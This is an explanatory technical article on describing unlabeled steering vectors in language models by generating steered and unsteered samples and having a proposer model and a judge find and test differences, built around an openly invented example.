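# Describing a steering vector by comparing steered and unsteered text

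## Steering vectors and what it means to describe one by its effects

A steering vector is a direction in the space of a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt and writes an answer. Researchers add the vector to those numbers while the model is writing, which can make the text angrier, switch it to French, or keep it focused on weddings. The technique is easy to apply because it doesn't change the model's weights or require special wording in the prompt. For many steering vectors, nobody knows beforehand how the text will change. One way to find out is to have the model respond to the same prompts with and without the vector, then ask a language model how the two sets of text differ. The answer is a description in ordinary language, and it can be wrong.

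### Adding a vector to a model's activations

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The model computes these probabilities using a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed here. At each token position, a layer receives a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, and passes a revised list to the next layer. These lists are called activations. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the list into a score for each token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

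A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and pushing the point in a fixed direction sometimes has a recognizable result. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, names truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties for which researchers have found such directions. Steering makes use of them. Let h be the activation at some chosen layer and v the steering vector, a list of the same length. The steered model carries on with

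h′ = h + αv

in place of h. The number α is the strength. With three dimensions instead of thousands, h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0, 1, 0) and α = 3 give h′ = (2, 2, 0.5).

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, added the vector at every token position, which is a common choice. All later layers then work from the altered activations. The effect also accumulates because the model predicts each token from the ones it has already produced, so a slight change to the first few words can lead to quite a different answer. A positive strength amplifies whatever the direction represents, and a negative strength suppresses it (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026). The strength has no natural unit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried strengths of up to 1000 on a small Qwen model and up to 10 on a Llama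 model, because the Qwen activations were about 45 times as long as the Llama activations.

### Where steering vectors come from

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two contrasting sets of prompts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones. One runs the model on both sets, averages the activations within each, and subtracts one mean from the other. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes a related method that averages steering vectors instead of activations. It uses the term in its original, much narrower sense of a vector that makes a model reproduce one exact sequence of words. Subtracting the mean of such vectors for negative texts from the mean for positive texts gives a direction toward positive sentiment. Today, a steering vector only has to shift what the model tends to write. People who build one from contrasting prompts have at least a guess about the shift, because they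 chose the contrast.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a second source of steering vectors. They are networks that break a model's activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Each feature has its own direction, which can be used as a steering vector. The SAE that Chalnev and colleagues used had 16,384 features for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. SAE features usually come with labels. A language model generates each label by describing what the passages that most activate the feature have in common.

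Other vectors are found by optimization without anyone specifying a behavior. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, started with a vector of zeros and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers to mathematics problems. The method in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* uses no reward and searches for a vector of fixed length that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and someone then has to read the output to learn what each one does. One vector, found with a single arithmetic prompt, made a small Qwen model solve arithmetic problems step by step, though nothing in the search specified this, and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%.

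### What a description claims

Language models normally sample their tokens at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so each prompt has a distribution of possible answers. A steering vector changes that distribution. Describing the vector by its effects means saying what is true more often of steered texts than of unsteered ones, for a given set of prompts and a given steering strength.

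The example used from here on is invented. It involves a chat model, an unlabeled steering vector, and a set of everyday requests, such as how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, what the Peace of Westphalia settled, and whether to repot a fern in winter. Without the vector, 20% of the model's answers end with a question to the user, such as "Would you like to know which products are safe for linen?" With the vector applied at one fixed strength, 30% do, and nothing else about the answers changes.

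A correct description of this vector is "The answer ends with a question to the user." Anyone can read a single text and decide whether this is true of it, which would be hard to do with "The answers are somehow more engaging." A description's validity is the share of steered texts it is true of minus the share of unsteered texts it is true of. Here that is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

In this example, 30% of steered answers end with a question, compared with 20% of unsteered answers. The difference is deliberately small, because a vector that made every answer rhyme could be described without any special method. If someone sorted a mix of equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts by labeling those that end with a question as steered and the rest as unsteered, they would correctly label 30% of the steered texts and 80% of the unsteered ones. That is 55% overall, compared with 50% for random guessing.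 It is still true that steering makes closing questions more common, but this describes a frequency across many texts and is a poor guide to whether any one text was steered.

Chalnev and colleagues made the same kind of measurement using SAE features instead of sentences. They generated short texts with and without a vector, ran both sets back through the model, and subtracted each feature's average activation on the unsteered texts from its average on the steered ones. This gave a list of 16,384 differences, which someone must still interpret using the features' labels. In one of their examples, the feature with the largest difference was a common one with no clear pattern. A description in words doesn't need this interpretation step, but someone or something must decide whether the words are true of each text.

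### The same vector under other prompts and strengths

The evidence for "this vector makes the model end with questions" supports a claim about the vector's effect on the tested prompts at the tested strength, not about what the vector means. If the prompts in the example had been requests for Python functions, the 30% might well have been 3%.

Changing only the strength of a steering vector can completely change how its effects should be described. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied an SAE feature in a Qwen model that was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the passages that activate it most. When asked about its identity, the unsteered model produced such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers. At strength 500, the voice of a contemplative philosopher replaced the disclaimer, and at 1000 the disclaimers had vanished. Only a minority of the texts at strength 500 were fully coherent, so this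 result is rough. They found a cleaner case in Gemma-2-2B, where steering a feature at strength −200 replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we" while the text stayed coherent by every measure they applied. Chalnev and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect with a vector aimed at London. At strength 100, the texts mentioned the city in many contexts, including a portrait gallery and somebody's mother's house. Above 160, they were almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions. "The text is about the London fashion scene" would therefore be a good description of the vector's effect above strength 160 but a bad one at 100.

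Braun reviews evidence that a vector with the intended effect on average often has no effect on particular prompts, and has the opposite effect on some. The added vector is the same every time, but its effect on the output depends on what the model would have written without it. Sinii and colleagues point this out for the last layer, where there are no further layers to complicate the effect. The same boost to a token's score matters a great deal if the token was already likely, and hardly at all if it was very unlikely. So the 30% in the invented example is an average over prompts, and may combine a large effect on requests for advice with no effect on requests for facts.

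The direction may also have effects that the prompts don't bring out, and the description leaves that possibility open. For example, it might represent something like eagerness to keep a conversation going, which shows up as closing questions in this setting and as cliffhangers in a short story.

### Why anyone needs such descriptions

Some vectors have no label, such as the optimized vectors above and the directions that Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, extracted from a model's own variation. They sampled 30 answers to one prompt, averaged the activations over each answer, and took the two directions along which the averages varied most. They then steered the model both ways along each direction and had a language model name the contrast in a word or so, such as "Formality" or "Sarcasm". When people compared the labels with the steered texts, 75.6% of their ratings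 were in the top two of five grades. This is encouraging for naming vectors from their output, but the ratings only measure whether a label suits the two extremes, not how much more often a reader would find sarcasm in steered text than in unsteered text.

Other vectors have labels that don't match their steering effects. An SAE label normally summarizes the inputs that activate a feature, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. Chalnev and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the names of months, but adding its direction made the model write the digits of years. On a closer look, the feature was active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year is the natural continuation. The result makes sense in hindsight, but the label "months" would still have misled anyone who steered with it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing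 Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how common the problem is. They gave a language model a feature's label and three sets of texts, one steered with that feature and two with random other features, and asked which set fitted the label. For one group of features in Gemma-2-2B, labels written from activating inputs led to the right choice 49.2% of the time, which is better than the 33% expected from guessing but not enough to rely on. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) adds that features picked for a close match with their inputs are relatively ineffective for steering, even when they look relevant to the concept.

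The third reason is that a vector may steer toward something nobody has put into words, and we can't tell by reasoning alone whether words for it exist. Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its mathematics, and the vector mostly raised the probability that the answer would begin with the word "To". Putting "To" at the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. This effect is easy to describe, though probably few people would have thought of it. A description that passes a test on new texts shows that words for the effect exist, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that they don't, since the search may have missed them.

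### Reading the vector without sampling text

Comparing an unknown vector with a collection of known ones is an unreliable way to recognize it, because vectors that do the same job can point in different directions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that retraining a vector for the same task from a different random seed gave a clearly different direction, and Braun found that vectors built from different styles of prompt differed in direction while performing about equally well. Directions are not fully interchangeable, however. Sinii and colleagues trained replacements at right angles to their original vectors at two layers, and neither replacement did as well as the original.

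Two more promising methods put the vector into words directly. Vocabulary projection multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, as if it were a final activation, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This takes a single matrix multiplication, and Sinii and colleagues first found "To" this way. It suits vectors added near the last layer, because the effect of a vector added early is transformed by many later layers before it reaches the output. The other method is to train a language model to answer questions about activations, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did in *Activation Oracles* with about a million training examples. One inserts the vector into the trained model's own activations and asks in plain English what it represents. Their procedure first rescales every vector to a standard length, so the answer cannot depend on the intended steering strength. Both methods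 take far less work per vector than generating and reading hundreds of texts, and either may suggest a good candidate description. In the invented example, vocabulary projection might produce a question mark, and a trained model might answer that the vector has to do with asking things. Neither result would include the 20% and 30% figures, which can only be measured from the texts.

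## Generating the steered and unsteered samples

A proposer can only describe differences that appear in the texts, so the way the samples are generated limits what it can find. Generating them requires choosing the prompts, the layer and token positions at which to add the vector, the steering strength, the sampling temperature, the length of the texts and the number of texts per prompt. The two sets must differ only in whether the vector is added.

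### Prompts

The shortest prompts in use are open-ended stems. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave their models three of them, such as "I think", and let each model continue for up to 25 tokens. A stem leaves the subject open, so the effect of a vector that favors some topic or vocabulary can easily appear in the continuation. Stems also suit base models, which continue a text but don't reliably answer requests, and they take little compute, which matters in a study of more than 12,000 features. But they don't reveal effects that depend on a request. The vector in the running example would probably seem to do nothing, because a model continuing "I think" has no user to question.

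*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses a fixed set of 20 chat requests, including one for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Each steering vector was the average difference in activations between a model given extra training on a narrow subject and the original model. Requests like the joke work well because a reader knows roughly what an ordinary answer looks like. For example, the word "cat" was plainly out of place when a model trained to express a love of cats began its joke with "a cozy cat coffee".

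Twenty requests cover few kinds of request, though. If a vector affects only questions about medication, and these make up 1% of what people ask, a random set of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). A thousand prompts from real conversations would contain about ten. Real prompts are therefore the best choice for learning what a vector does in ordinary use, although they need some cleaning because people paste in partial documents or repeat the same question.

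Real prompts also differ from each other far more than the steered and unsteered answers to any one prompt do, so both sets of answers should come from the same prompts. If the model is steered on one batch of prompts and unsteered on another, and the first batch happens to contain more cooking questions, the proposer will report that the steered texts are more often about food. That is true of the texts, but the difference comes from the prompts rather than the steering.

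Behavior also varies with topic. Suppose half the requests in the running example ask for advice and half for facts. Without the vector, 35% of the advice answers and 5% of the factual ones end with a question, which averages to the 20% given earlier. If advice makes up 60% of the steered batch and 40% of the unsteered batch, closing questions will be 6 percentage points more common in the steered batch even if the vector does nothing. Paired samples use the same requests on both sides, which removes this difference. Any remaining difference in topic comes from the vector or from the randomness of sampling.

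### Layer and token positions

SAE features and trained vectors should be added at the layer they belong to. A vector built from contrasting prompts can be computed at any layer, and the usual choice is a middle one. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes a search over 28 layers and 8 strengths for a vector that runs from calm to stormy prose, and steering worked best in the middle layers. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) report in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that steering at middle to late layers promoted words more closely tied to the intended concept than steering at early layers did. A vector added too early may therefore produce differences with no obvious theme, and the describer may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to describe.

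Adding the vector at every token position usually includes the prompt, which changes how the model processes the request as well as how it writes the answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes alternatives, such as adding the vector only at the first few positions, starting from the last token of the prompt, or reducing its strength as the text goes on. Samples generated in these ways could easily miss an effect on how answers end. If the vector is no longer being added by the twentieth token, it can only produce more closing questions indirectly, through the opening words. It is safest to generate the samples with the same steering method that people will use in practice.

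### Strength

At very low strengths, the steered and unsteered texts are practically the same, and a proposer asked for differences will name accidental ones. If the strength is very high, the model repeats itself or writes gibberish, and the proposer describes that instead. The cat-loving model is a mild example of this second problem. A language model that examined it using steered texts correctly identified the interest in cats, but also mentioned "repetitive phrases", which were probably due more to the steering strength than to the interest in cats.

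Incoherence caused by a high steering strength obscures slight effects the most. If the strength in the running example were high enough to make 15% of the steered answers incoherent, "The answer is incoherent" would have a validity of about 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the closing question. The proposer would therefore be correct to rank incoherence first.

#### How text changes as strength increases

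Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicted how steering strength affects token probabilities in a simplified model, where each concept is a separate set of tokens and the steering vector is a difference between two averages. They then checked the predictions on eleven real language models. As the strength increases, the probabilities of most tokens rise to a peak and then fall. Tokens that belong to the intended concept peak later than the others, so over some range of strengths their probabilities are still rising while the others' fall. A few tokens never peak, and these dominate at high strengths.

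As steering strength increases, the share of texts that express the concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve. This share was estimated from 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and a language model classified each completion by whether the concept was present. The curve sometimes lost its S shape because a dash or a full stop had become the most likely token.

They also measured cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. Steering raised it in every model, and in their theory the increase grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the increase to about a quarter, while the shift in token probabilities only falls to about half. This is an argument for steering moderately and generating more texts.

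At extreme strengths, the prompt has almost no effect on the output. In the earlier three-dimensional example, where v = (0, 1, 0), a strength of 1000 instead of 3 would give a steered activation of (2, 999, 0.5), which points almost exactly along v. Models rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so almost nothing of h remains. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the strength grows, the next-token scores approach those that vocabulary projection gives for the rescaled v. At strength 200, the most likely next tokens for a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Such output shows which words the vector promotes, but very little about how the model behaves at a usable strength.

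#### Fixing the KL divergence

One way to set the strength is to decide in advance how much the vector should change the model's predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change:

KL = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models assign to token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the vector changes nothing. If the unsteered model gives two tokens 50% each, the divergence is about 0.25 when the steered model gives one of them 84%, and about 0.5 when it gives one of them 95%.

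Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose these two values. For each feature, they looked for positive and negative strengths at which the next-token divergence, averaged over their open-ended prompts, was 0.25 and 0.5, which gave four strengths per feature. They fixed the feature's activation at a set value instead of adding a multiple of its direction, but the rule works the same way for both. They also tried 0.5 and 1 on 800 features and got similar results but more degenerate text, so they kept the lower pair.

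The rule needs no judge and puts vectors of very different lengths on a common scale, but it uses the divergence at only one token. The vector in the running example may hardly affect the first word of an answer and have most of its effect near the end. Reaching a divergence of 0.25 at the first word could then require a strength far above the useful range. Averaging the divergence over all positions of some unsteered answers should avoid this problem.

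#### Searching for the highest coherent strength

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* chooses the steering strength by grading whole texts for coherence. It first rescales the vector to the average length of the model's activations at that layer, then runs a binary search over strengths from 0 to 100. At each strength, the model writes ten answers to one prompt, and a second language model grades each for coherence. If at least eight pass, the search moves to the upper half of the remaining range, and otherwise to the lower half. After ten steps, it repeats the search with two more prompts, using five steps each and a narrower range, and averages the three results. This generates 200 texts in total.

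The test is noisy because it uses only ten answers. A strength at which only 70% of answers are coherent still passes 38% of the time, and the search never returns to a range it has ruled out. The threshold also allows up to a fifth of the answers to be incoherent. That did little harm in the study, which aimed to make a strong hidden theme as visible as possible. In the running example, however, incoherence could be up to 20 percentage points more common in steered than in unsteered text, which is twice the difference in closing questions.

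*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a similar search, between 0 and 10, to reach a chosen average level of coherence, then measures how strongly a trait appears at that level. This helps when comparing several vectors, because it keeps differences in coherence from being mistaken for differences between the vectors.

#### Sweeping over strengths

A sweep tries several strengths. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* used eight, from 0.05 to 0.5 times the average length of the activations at the layer, and discarded settings whose texts scored too low on coherence. Stating strengths as fractions of this average makes them easier to compare between models.

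A sweep is useful mainly because it shows how the effect changes with strength, and the pattern varies between studies. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a roughly single-peaked effect, and in some settings it does not use the best strength because of side effects. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), the effect levels off as strength increases. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that a Qwen model's answers under uniform steering became less coherent at higher strengths without getting longer, so checking the length of the texts cannot replace reading them.

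Many of these studies targeted a known behavior, so the strength could be chosen to produce as much of it as possible. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength before the text clearly degenerates, then choosing the strength below it that gives the most of the concept for an acceptable loss of quality. With an unlabeled vector, only the first step is possible because there is no known concept to measure. Sampling at several strengths below the limit is a sensible substitute for the second step.

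The strength should also be chosen using prompts that are not in the later test. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models toward and away from telling users what they want to hear, notes that choosing the strength on the test data would inflate the results, and it uses half of its questions for tuning. The study of cultural values set aside 120 of its 300 training samples for the same purpose.

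### Temperature, length and samples per prompt

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1, the model samples tokens from its own probabilities. Lower values favor the more likely tokens, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. Temperature 0 can hide a vector's effect completely. If the vector raises one token's probability from 20% to 30% while another token stays at 50%, the text doesn't change. Higher temperatures produce more unlikely tokens, but also more mistakes. The 20-request study sampled its steered texts at 1.1. To describe ordinary behavior, the obvious choice is the temperature at which people normally run the model.

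No temperature makes every effect visible. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's tokens may become more likely but still be too rare to appear in samples. For example, a vector might raise the probability of a word at one point in the answer tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. With 200 answers in each set, the expected number of occurrences at that point is 0.02 without steering and 0.2 with it, so the word most likely appears in neither set.

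Text length also limits what the describer can see. Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped at 25 tokens, and the language model that examined the cat-loving model read texts cut off after 200 characters. Both limits leave enough text to show a topic but not a closing question, because few answers would reach their end. A limit that cuts off only some answers can also create a false difference. If the steered answers are longer and hit the limit more often, closing questions will seem rarer in them than they are.

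With a fixed budget, it's usually better to use many prompts with one pair each than a few prompts with many pairs. Suppose the vector raises closing questions from 35% to 55% on requests for advice and has no effect on requests for facts, so that the overall rate goes from 20% to 30%. With m randomly chosen prompts and k pairs for each, the typical random error of the estimated average effect is

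√( τ²/m + s²/(mk) )

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect from prompt to prompt, and s² is the variance of the difference within a pair for a given prompt. In this case τ = 0.10 and s² = 0.285. For 200 pairs from 200 prompts, the error is 3.8 points. For 200 pairs from 10 prompts it is 4.9 points, and no number of additional pairs from the same 10 prompts would bring it below 3.2, because the first term depends only on the number of prompts.

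The gap in precision is modest here, but there is another reason to use many prompts. A proposer that reads twenty answers about the same tablecloth may mistake a peculiarity of that request for a general effect of the vector. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that some variation between prompts is unavoidable. On their account, each prompt has its own best direction toward a fluent answer that expresses the concept, and a general-purpose vector always deviates from it somewhat. Whether the deviation helps or hinders depends on how other concepts combine in that prompt, which can't be predicted. If they are right, the average over many prompts is more predictable than the result for any single prompt.

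Drawing many samples from one prompt makes sense when you want to study that particular prompt. It also shows whether an apparent effect on that prompt's outputs is real or due to chance.

### Control samples

Even a real difference between steered and unsteered texts may have little to do with the vector's direction. Three kinds of control samples, all generated from the same prompts, help test whether the direction matters.

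Another sample can be generated by drawing a list of random numbers, rescaling it to the length of the steering vector and adding it at the same strength. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this random vector is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the steering vector, so it shows the effect of an equally strong push in an arbitrary direction. If closing questions also rise to 30% with random vectors, the increase is a general reaction to disturbance. Several random vectors are better than one, since any one of them could have an effect of its own. *Playing Devil's Advocate* compares each vector with ten random ones at the same coefficient, and flags a setting as degraded when its results approach those of the random vectors and the model seems to answer by chance.

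Vectors of equal length may not disturb the model equally, because it may be more sensitive to some directions than to others. A stricter control matches the KL divergence instead of length. Another option is to use random other features, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. This tests something slightly different, namely whether a description fits this feature better than it fits other features of the same model.

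If the direction governs closing questions, subtracting the vector should make them rarer. In the running example, adding it raises the odds of a closing question from 20:80 to 30:70. If subtracting it lowers the odds by the same factor, the rate falls to about 13%. If adding and subtracting the vector both move the rate the same way, that points to general disruption. In the analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, most concepts unrelated to the vector lose their probability when steering is very strong in either direction. Finding no opposite effect is weaker evidence, since a behavior that is already rare has little room to fall. Steering can also be harder in one direction than the other. In the experiments with calm and stormy prose, steering from calm to storm worked readily, but steering back was harder.

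Generating samples at several strengths helps distinguish the vector's effects from chance differences. A real effect should grow with strength, at least at low strengths. In the example, the rate at half strength should be about 25%, assuming the odds change by a constant factor for each equal step in strength. A difference that is present at full strength, absent at half and reversed at three quarters is more likely to be due to chance. This comparison only works below the point where the text degrades, because the studies above found effects that level off or decline at high strengths.

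None of these controls shows how many differences the procedure would report if there were no vector at all. Measuring that requires a null comparison between two unsteered answers to each prompt. The second unsteered answer is simplest to generate along with the other samples.

### A sampling plan for the running example

The following plan uses 750 everyday requests, split at random into three groups. Near-duplicates stay together, so that two questions about wine stains, for example, don't end up in different groups. The model runs at temperature 1, steering adds the vector at every position, and the length limit is high enough for nearly all answers to finish.

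| Prompts | Texts for each prompt | Total texts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for calibration | 1 unsteered, 8 steered at different strengths | 450 | Choosing the strength |
| 200 for discovery | 2 unsteered, 1 steered | 600 | Reading by the proposer |
| 500 held out | 2 unsteered, 1 steered at full strength, 1 at half strength, 1 with the negative vector, 1 with a random vector | 3,000 | Testing the descriptions |

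The eight calibration strengths run from 0.05 to 0.5 times the average activation length. Full strength is the highest one at which the steered set has at most one more incoherent answer in 50 than the unsteered set. This is stricter than the eight-in-ten rule but still approximate, because even if none of the 50 answers is incoherent, the true rate could be as high as 6%. If no strength passes, lower ones are needed. The random-vector samples use ten different vectors on 50 prompts each.

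The proposer receives only texts from the discovery prompts. If the vector behaves as described, about 60 of the 200 steered answers in that group will end with a question, compared with about 40 of the 200 unsteered answers in either set. A batch of 20 pairs will then contain, on average, six steered answers and four unsteered answers that end with a question.

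## Getting candidate descriptions from a language model

In a batch of 20 pairs from the running example, we would expect six steered texts and four unsteered texts to end with a question. Many accidental differences are at least as large, and a proposer that sees only this batch cannot tell which differences would persist in new texts. The methods below therefore treat the proposer's suggestions as candidates and use a second step to decide which to keep.

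### Guessing from a few texts and checking on many

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, set out the two-step method that later work builds on. Their proposer was GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens, so each prompt had room for about five texts from each set. The prompt listed these texts and ended with an unfinished sentence for GPT-3 to complete, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1".

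Five texts from each set are a poor basis for a guess when the sets overlap. In the running example, if someone draws five steered and five unsteered answers at random, the steered answers contain more closing questions only 50% of the time. The two groups contain equally many 27% of the time, and the unsteered answers contain more 23% of the time.

To get around this, the researchers looked for texts that were typical of the difference between the two sets. They trained a small classifier to predict which set a text came from, and ranked the texts in each set by the classifier's confidence. A third of the prompts used texts from the top 5%, a third used the top 20%, and the rest used the whole set. For each level, they drew ten random groups of texts and had GPT-3 complete each prompt twice, which gave 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidates.

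In the running example, a classifier that had learned to detect closing questions would rank the steered answers that have them highest. The proposer would then see five closing questions in the steered texts and none in the unsteered ones, so it would be likely to notice the difference. But with only 200 texts on each side, a classifier can easily learn chance patterns, and the proposer would then see texts selected for those patterns. Training the classifier on half of the discovery prompts and ranking only the texts from the other half reduces this risk. The selected texts also exaggerate how common the difference is, so they can't be used to estimate its frequency.

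In the second step, an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model called UnifiedQA judged the candidates. For each candidate, it read 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set, and decided whether the candidate was truer of the first text in each pair than of the second. The researchers ranked the 60 candidates by how well these decisions separated the two sets, and kept the top five. They also fine-tuned both models for their tasks, using 302 descriptions with examples of texts that did and didn't fit each one. GPT-3 wrote most of the examples and crowdworkers checked them.

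The test used 54 classification datasets for which people had already described how the two classes differed. The researchers rated how close the best of the system's top five descriptions came to the human one, without knowing which version of the system had produced them.

| Proposer | Re-ranking by a judge | Tasks with a description close to the human one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, untuned | No | 4 of 54 |
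| The same | Yes | 17 of 54 |
| The same, fine-tuned | Yes | 33 of 54 |
| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned | Yes | 41 of 54 |

A version that could only repeat descriptions from the training data succeeded on 10 tasks, so the fine-tuned models did more than repeat those descriptions. The best version's first description was close to the human one in 32 tasks, and one of its next four was close in another nine, so it helps to test several candidates rather than only the first.

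Some of the failures were absurd. For a set of questions that ask about an entity, the best of the five descriptions was that the text contains a word that rhymes with "tree". Zhong and colleagues also saw candidates that were unrelated to the texts or that described a single text at length. Other apparent failures were errors in the human description. For one dataset, the human description contrasted subjective with objective sentences, but the system described the objective ones as plot summaries of films. This counted as a miss, although the dataset's creators had taken those sentences from plot summaries.

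In a smaller comparison with a human expert, one of the researchers read 20 texts from each of ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences and described each cluster. He then picked the best of the system's five descriptions for each cluster. Crowdworkers using the system's descriptions could tell texts in a cluster from other texts 80% of the time, compared with 77% using his.

All of these results come from GPT-3-era models. In the studies discussed next, newer models produce usable candidates with prompting alone, so fine-tuning the proposer is no longer necessary. Re-ranking is likely to remain useful, because it checks each candidate on far more texts than the proposer was given.

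### Telling the proposer what to look for

Two sets of text often differ in several ways, and the most obvious difference may not be the one of interest. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a goal to the proposer prompt, such as comparing the side effects that patients report for two drugs. They called the task D5.

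They also split every collection of texts into an exploration half and a validation half. The proposer and the automatic judge used only the exploration half, and people then checked a selection of the findings on the validation half. The split matters because a description that fits chance features of the exploration texts could easily pass a test on those same texts. The discovery and held-out prompts in the sampling plan above serve the same purpose.

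Each D5 prompt held up to 25 texts from each set. The researchers chose them with a classifier, as before, but also balanced them so that no single word was much more common on one side. They did this to stop the proposer from reporting simple word frequencies. Balancing is questionable for steering vectors because a single word can be most of the effect, as with the vector that made mathematics answers begin with "To". Counting words in the two sets takes almost no computation and finds such effects directly, so it makes more sense to count words separately and give the proposer the texts as they are.

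#### What a goal adds

The benchmark for measuring the benefit of a goal had 300 artificial problems with known answers. Each problem had two sets of ten texts that differed in two ways. One difference was a distractor that separated the sets completely, such as English versus French. The other difference, such as sports versus art, was the one relevant to the goal, and it held for between 60% and 100% of the texts.

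Stating the goal raised the share of correct answers from 15% to 27% for GPT-4, and from 2% to 12% for the older text-davinci-003, when a judge picked the best candidate. Without the judge, GPT-4 got 8% right when it had the goal. These numbers are low partly because an answer had to mean the same as the known difference. If similar answers also count, GPT-4 with a judge reached 53% with the goal and 43% without it. In a version made from *New York Times* articles, where the two differences were topic and location, stating the goal raised GPT-4's score from 28% to 55%.

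Part of this gain comes from how the benchmark defines a correct answer. It counts "The text is in English" as an error even though this is true of one of the sets, and a proposer without a goal has no information to rule it out. But if an unlabeled steering vector switches the answers to French, the person studying it wants to find that out.

The researchers also tested prompts that included a goal on real problems, such as comparing customer reviews or political speeches. They rated 400 candidates without knowing which ones came from those prompts. They judged 79% of the candidates fully relevant to the goal when the prompt included it, compared with 52% when it didn't.

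#### What a goal may cost

A goal can also bias the proposer toward what the user expects. Suppose a user suspects that the vector in the running example makes the model flatter people, and states the goal as "find out how set A is more sycophantic". The proposer will probably list praise, agreement and compliments, since almost any batch of chat answers contains some of each. It may rank closing questions below them or omit closing questions entirely. A judge working on new texts should reject the false candidates, but it can't add closing questions if the proposer left them out.

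Zhong and colleagues guarded against a related problem in D5. Some of their prompts included example descriptions to show the proposer what a useful answer looks like. Because the proposer might have copied an example, they confirmed that a finding was clearly different from the examples before reporting it.

Some evidence suggests that a goal doesn't have to make the proposer's suggestions more obvious. The raters also scored each candidate from 0 to 2 for novelty, meaning how hard it would be to think of without seeing the texts. The average was 1.24 with a goal and 0.97 without. However, the raters judged novelty without regard to whether the candidates were true. The D5 goals were also fairly neutral, since they named a subject, such as side effects, and left the answer open.

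For an unlabeled vector, a sensible compromise is to give the proposer no goal in some batches and a neutral one in others, such as "find differences in how the answers treat the user". Someone who already suspects a specific difference can write it down as a description and test it with the other candidates, without using the proposer.

#### How large the D5 differences were

The full system produced 3,296 findings on real collections of text. The researchers picked 21 that looked relevant and likely to hold up, and paid crowdworkers to check them on the validation half. Thirteen were statistically significant after correcting for the number of findings tested. Their validities ranged from 0.03 to 0.21, with a median of 0.09. For example, reviews of a low-cost airline mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of its parent company, with a validity of 0.16. The difference of 0.10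 in the running example is therefore about as large as the real differences this approach has found in other kinds of text.

Zhong and colleagues also tried to train a better proposer by having a model generate several candidates, score them, and learn from the best ones. Average validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by the model's own scores, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 by human ratings.

### Comparing answers pair by pair

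Both of these systems compare sets of texts that don't have to correspond to each other. When samples are paired, a proposer can read them side by side. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used such pairs to find differences between chat models.

Each round of VibeCheck starts with 20 requests and the answers to them from the two models being compared. GPT-4o reads the pairs in batches of five and lists the differences as axes with a low and a high end, such as a tone that runs from formal to friendly. The batches produce many overlapping axes, so the system groups those with similar wording and has GPT-4o remove near-duplicates, usually until ten or fewer are left. For each pair in a larger set, two judges then decide which answer is higher on each axis. The system drops an axis if the judges disagree on it too much or if it doesn't separate the models.

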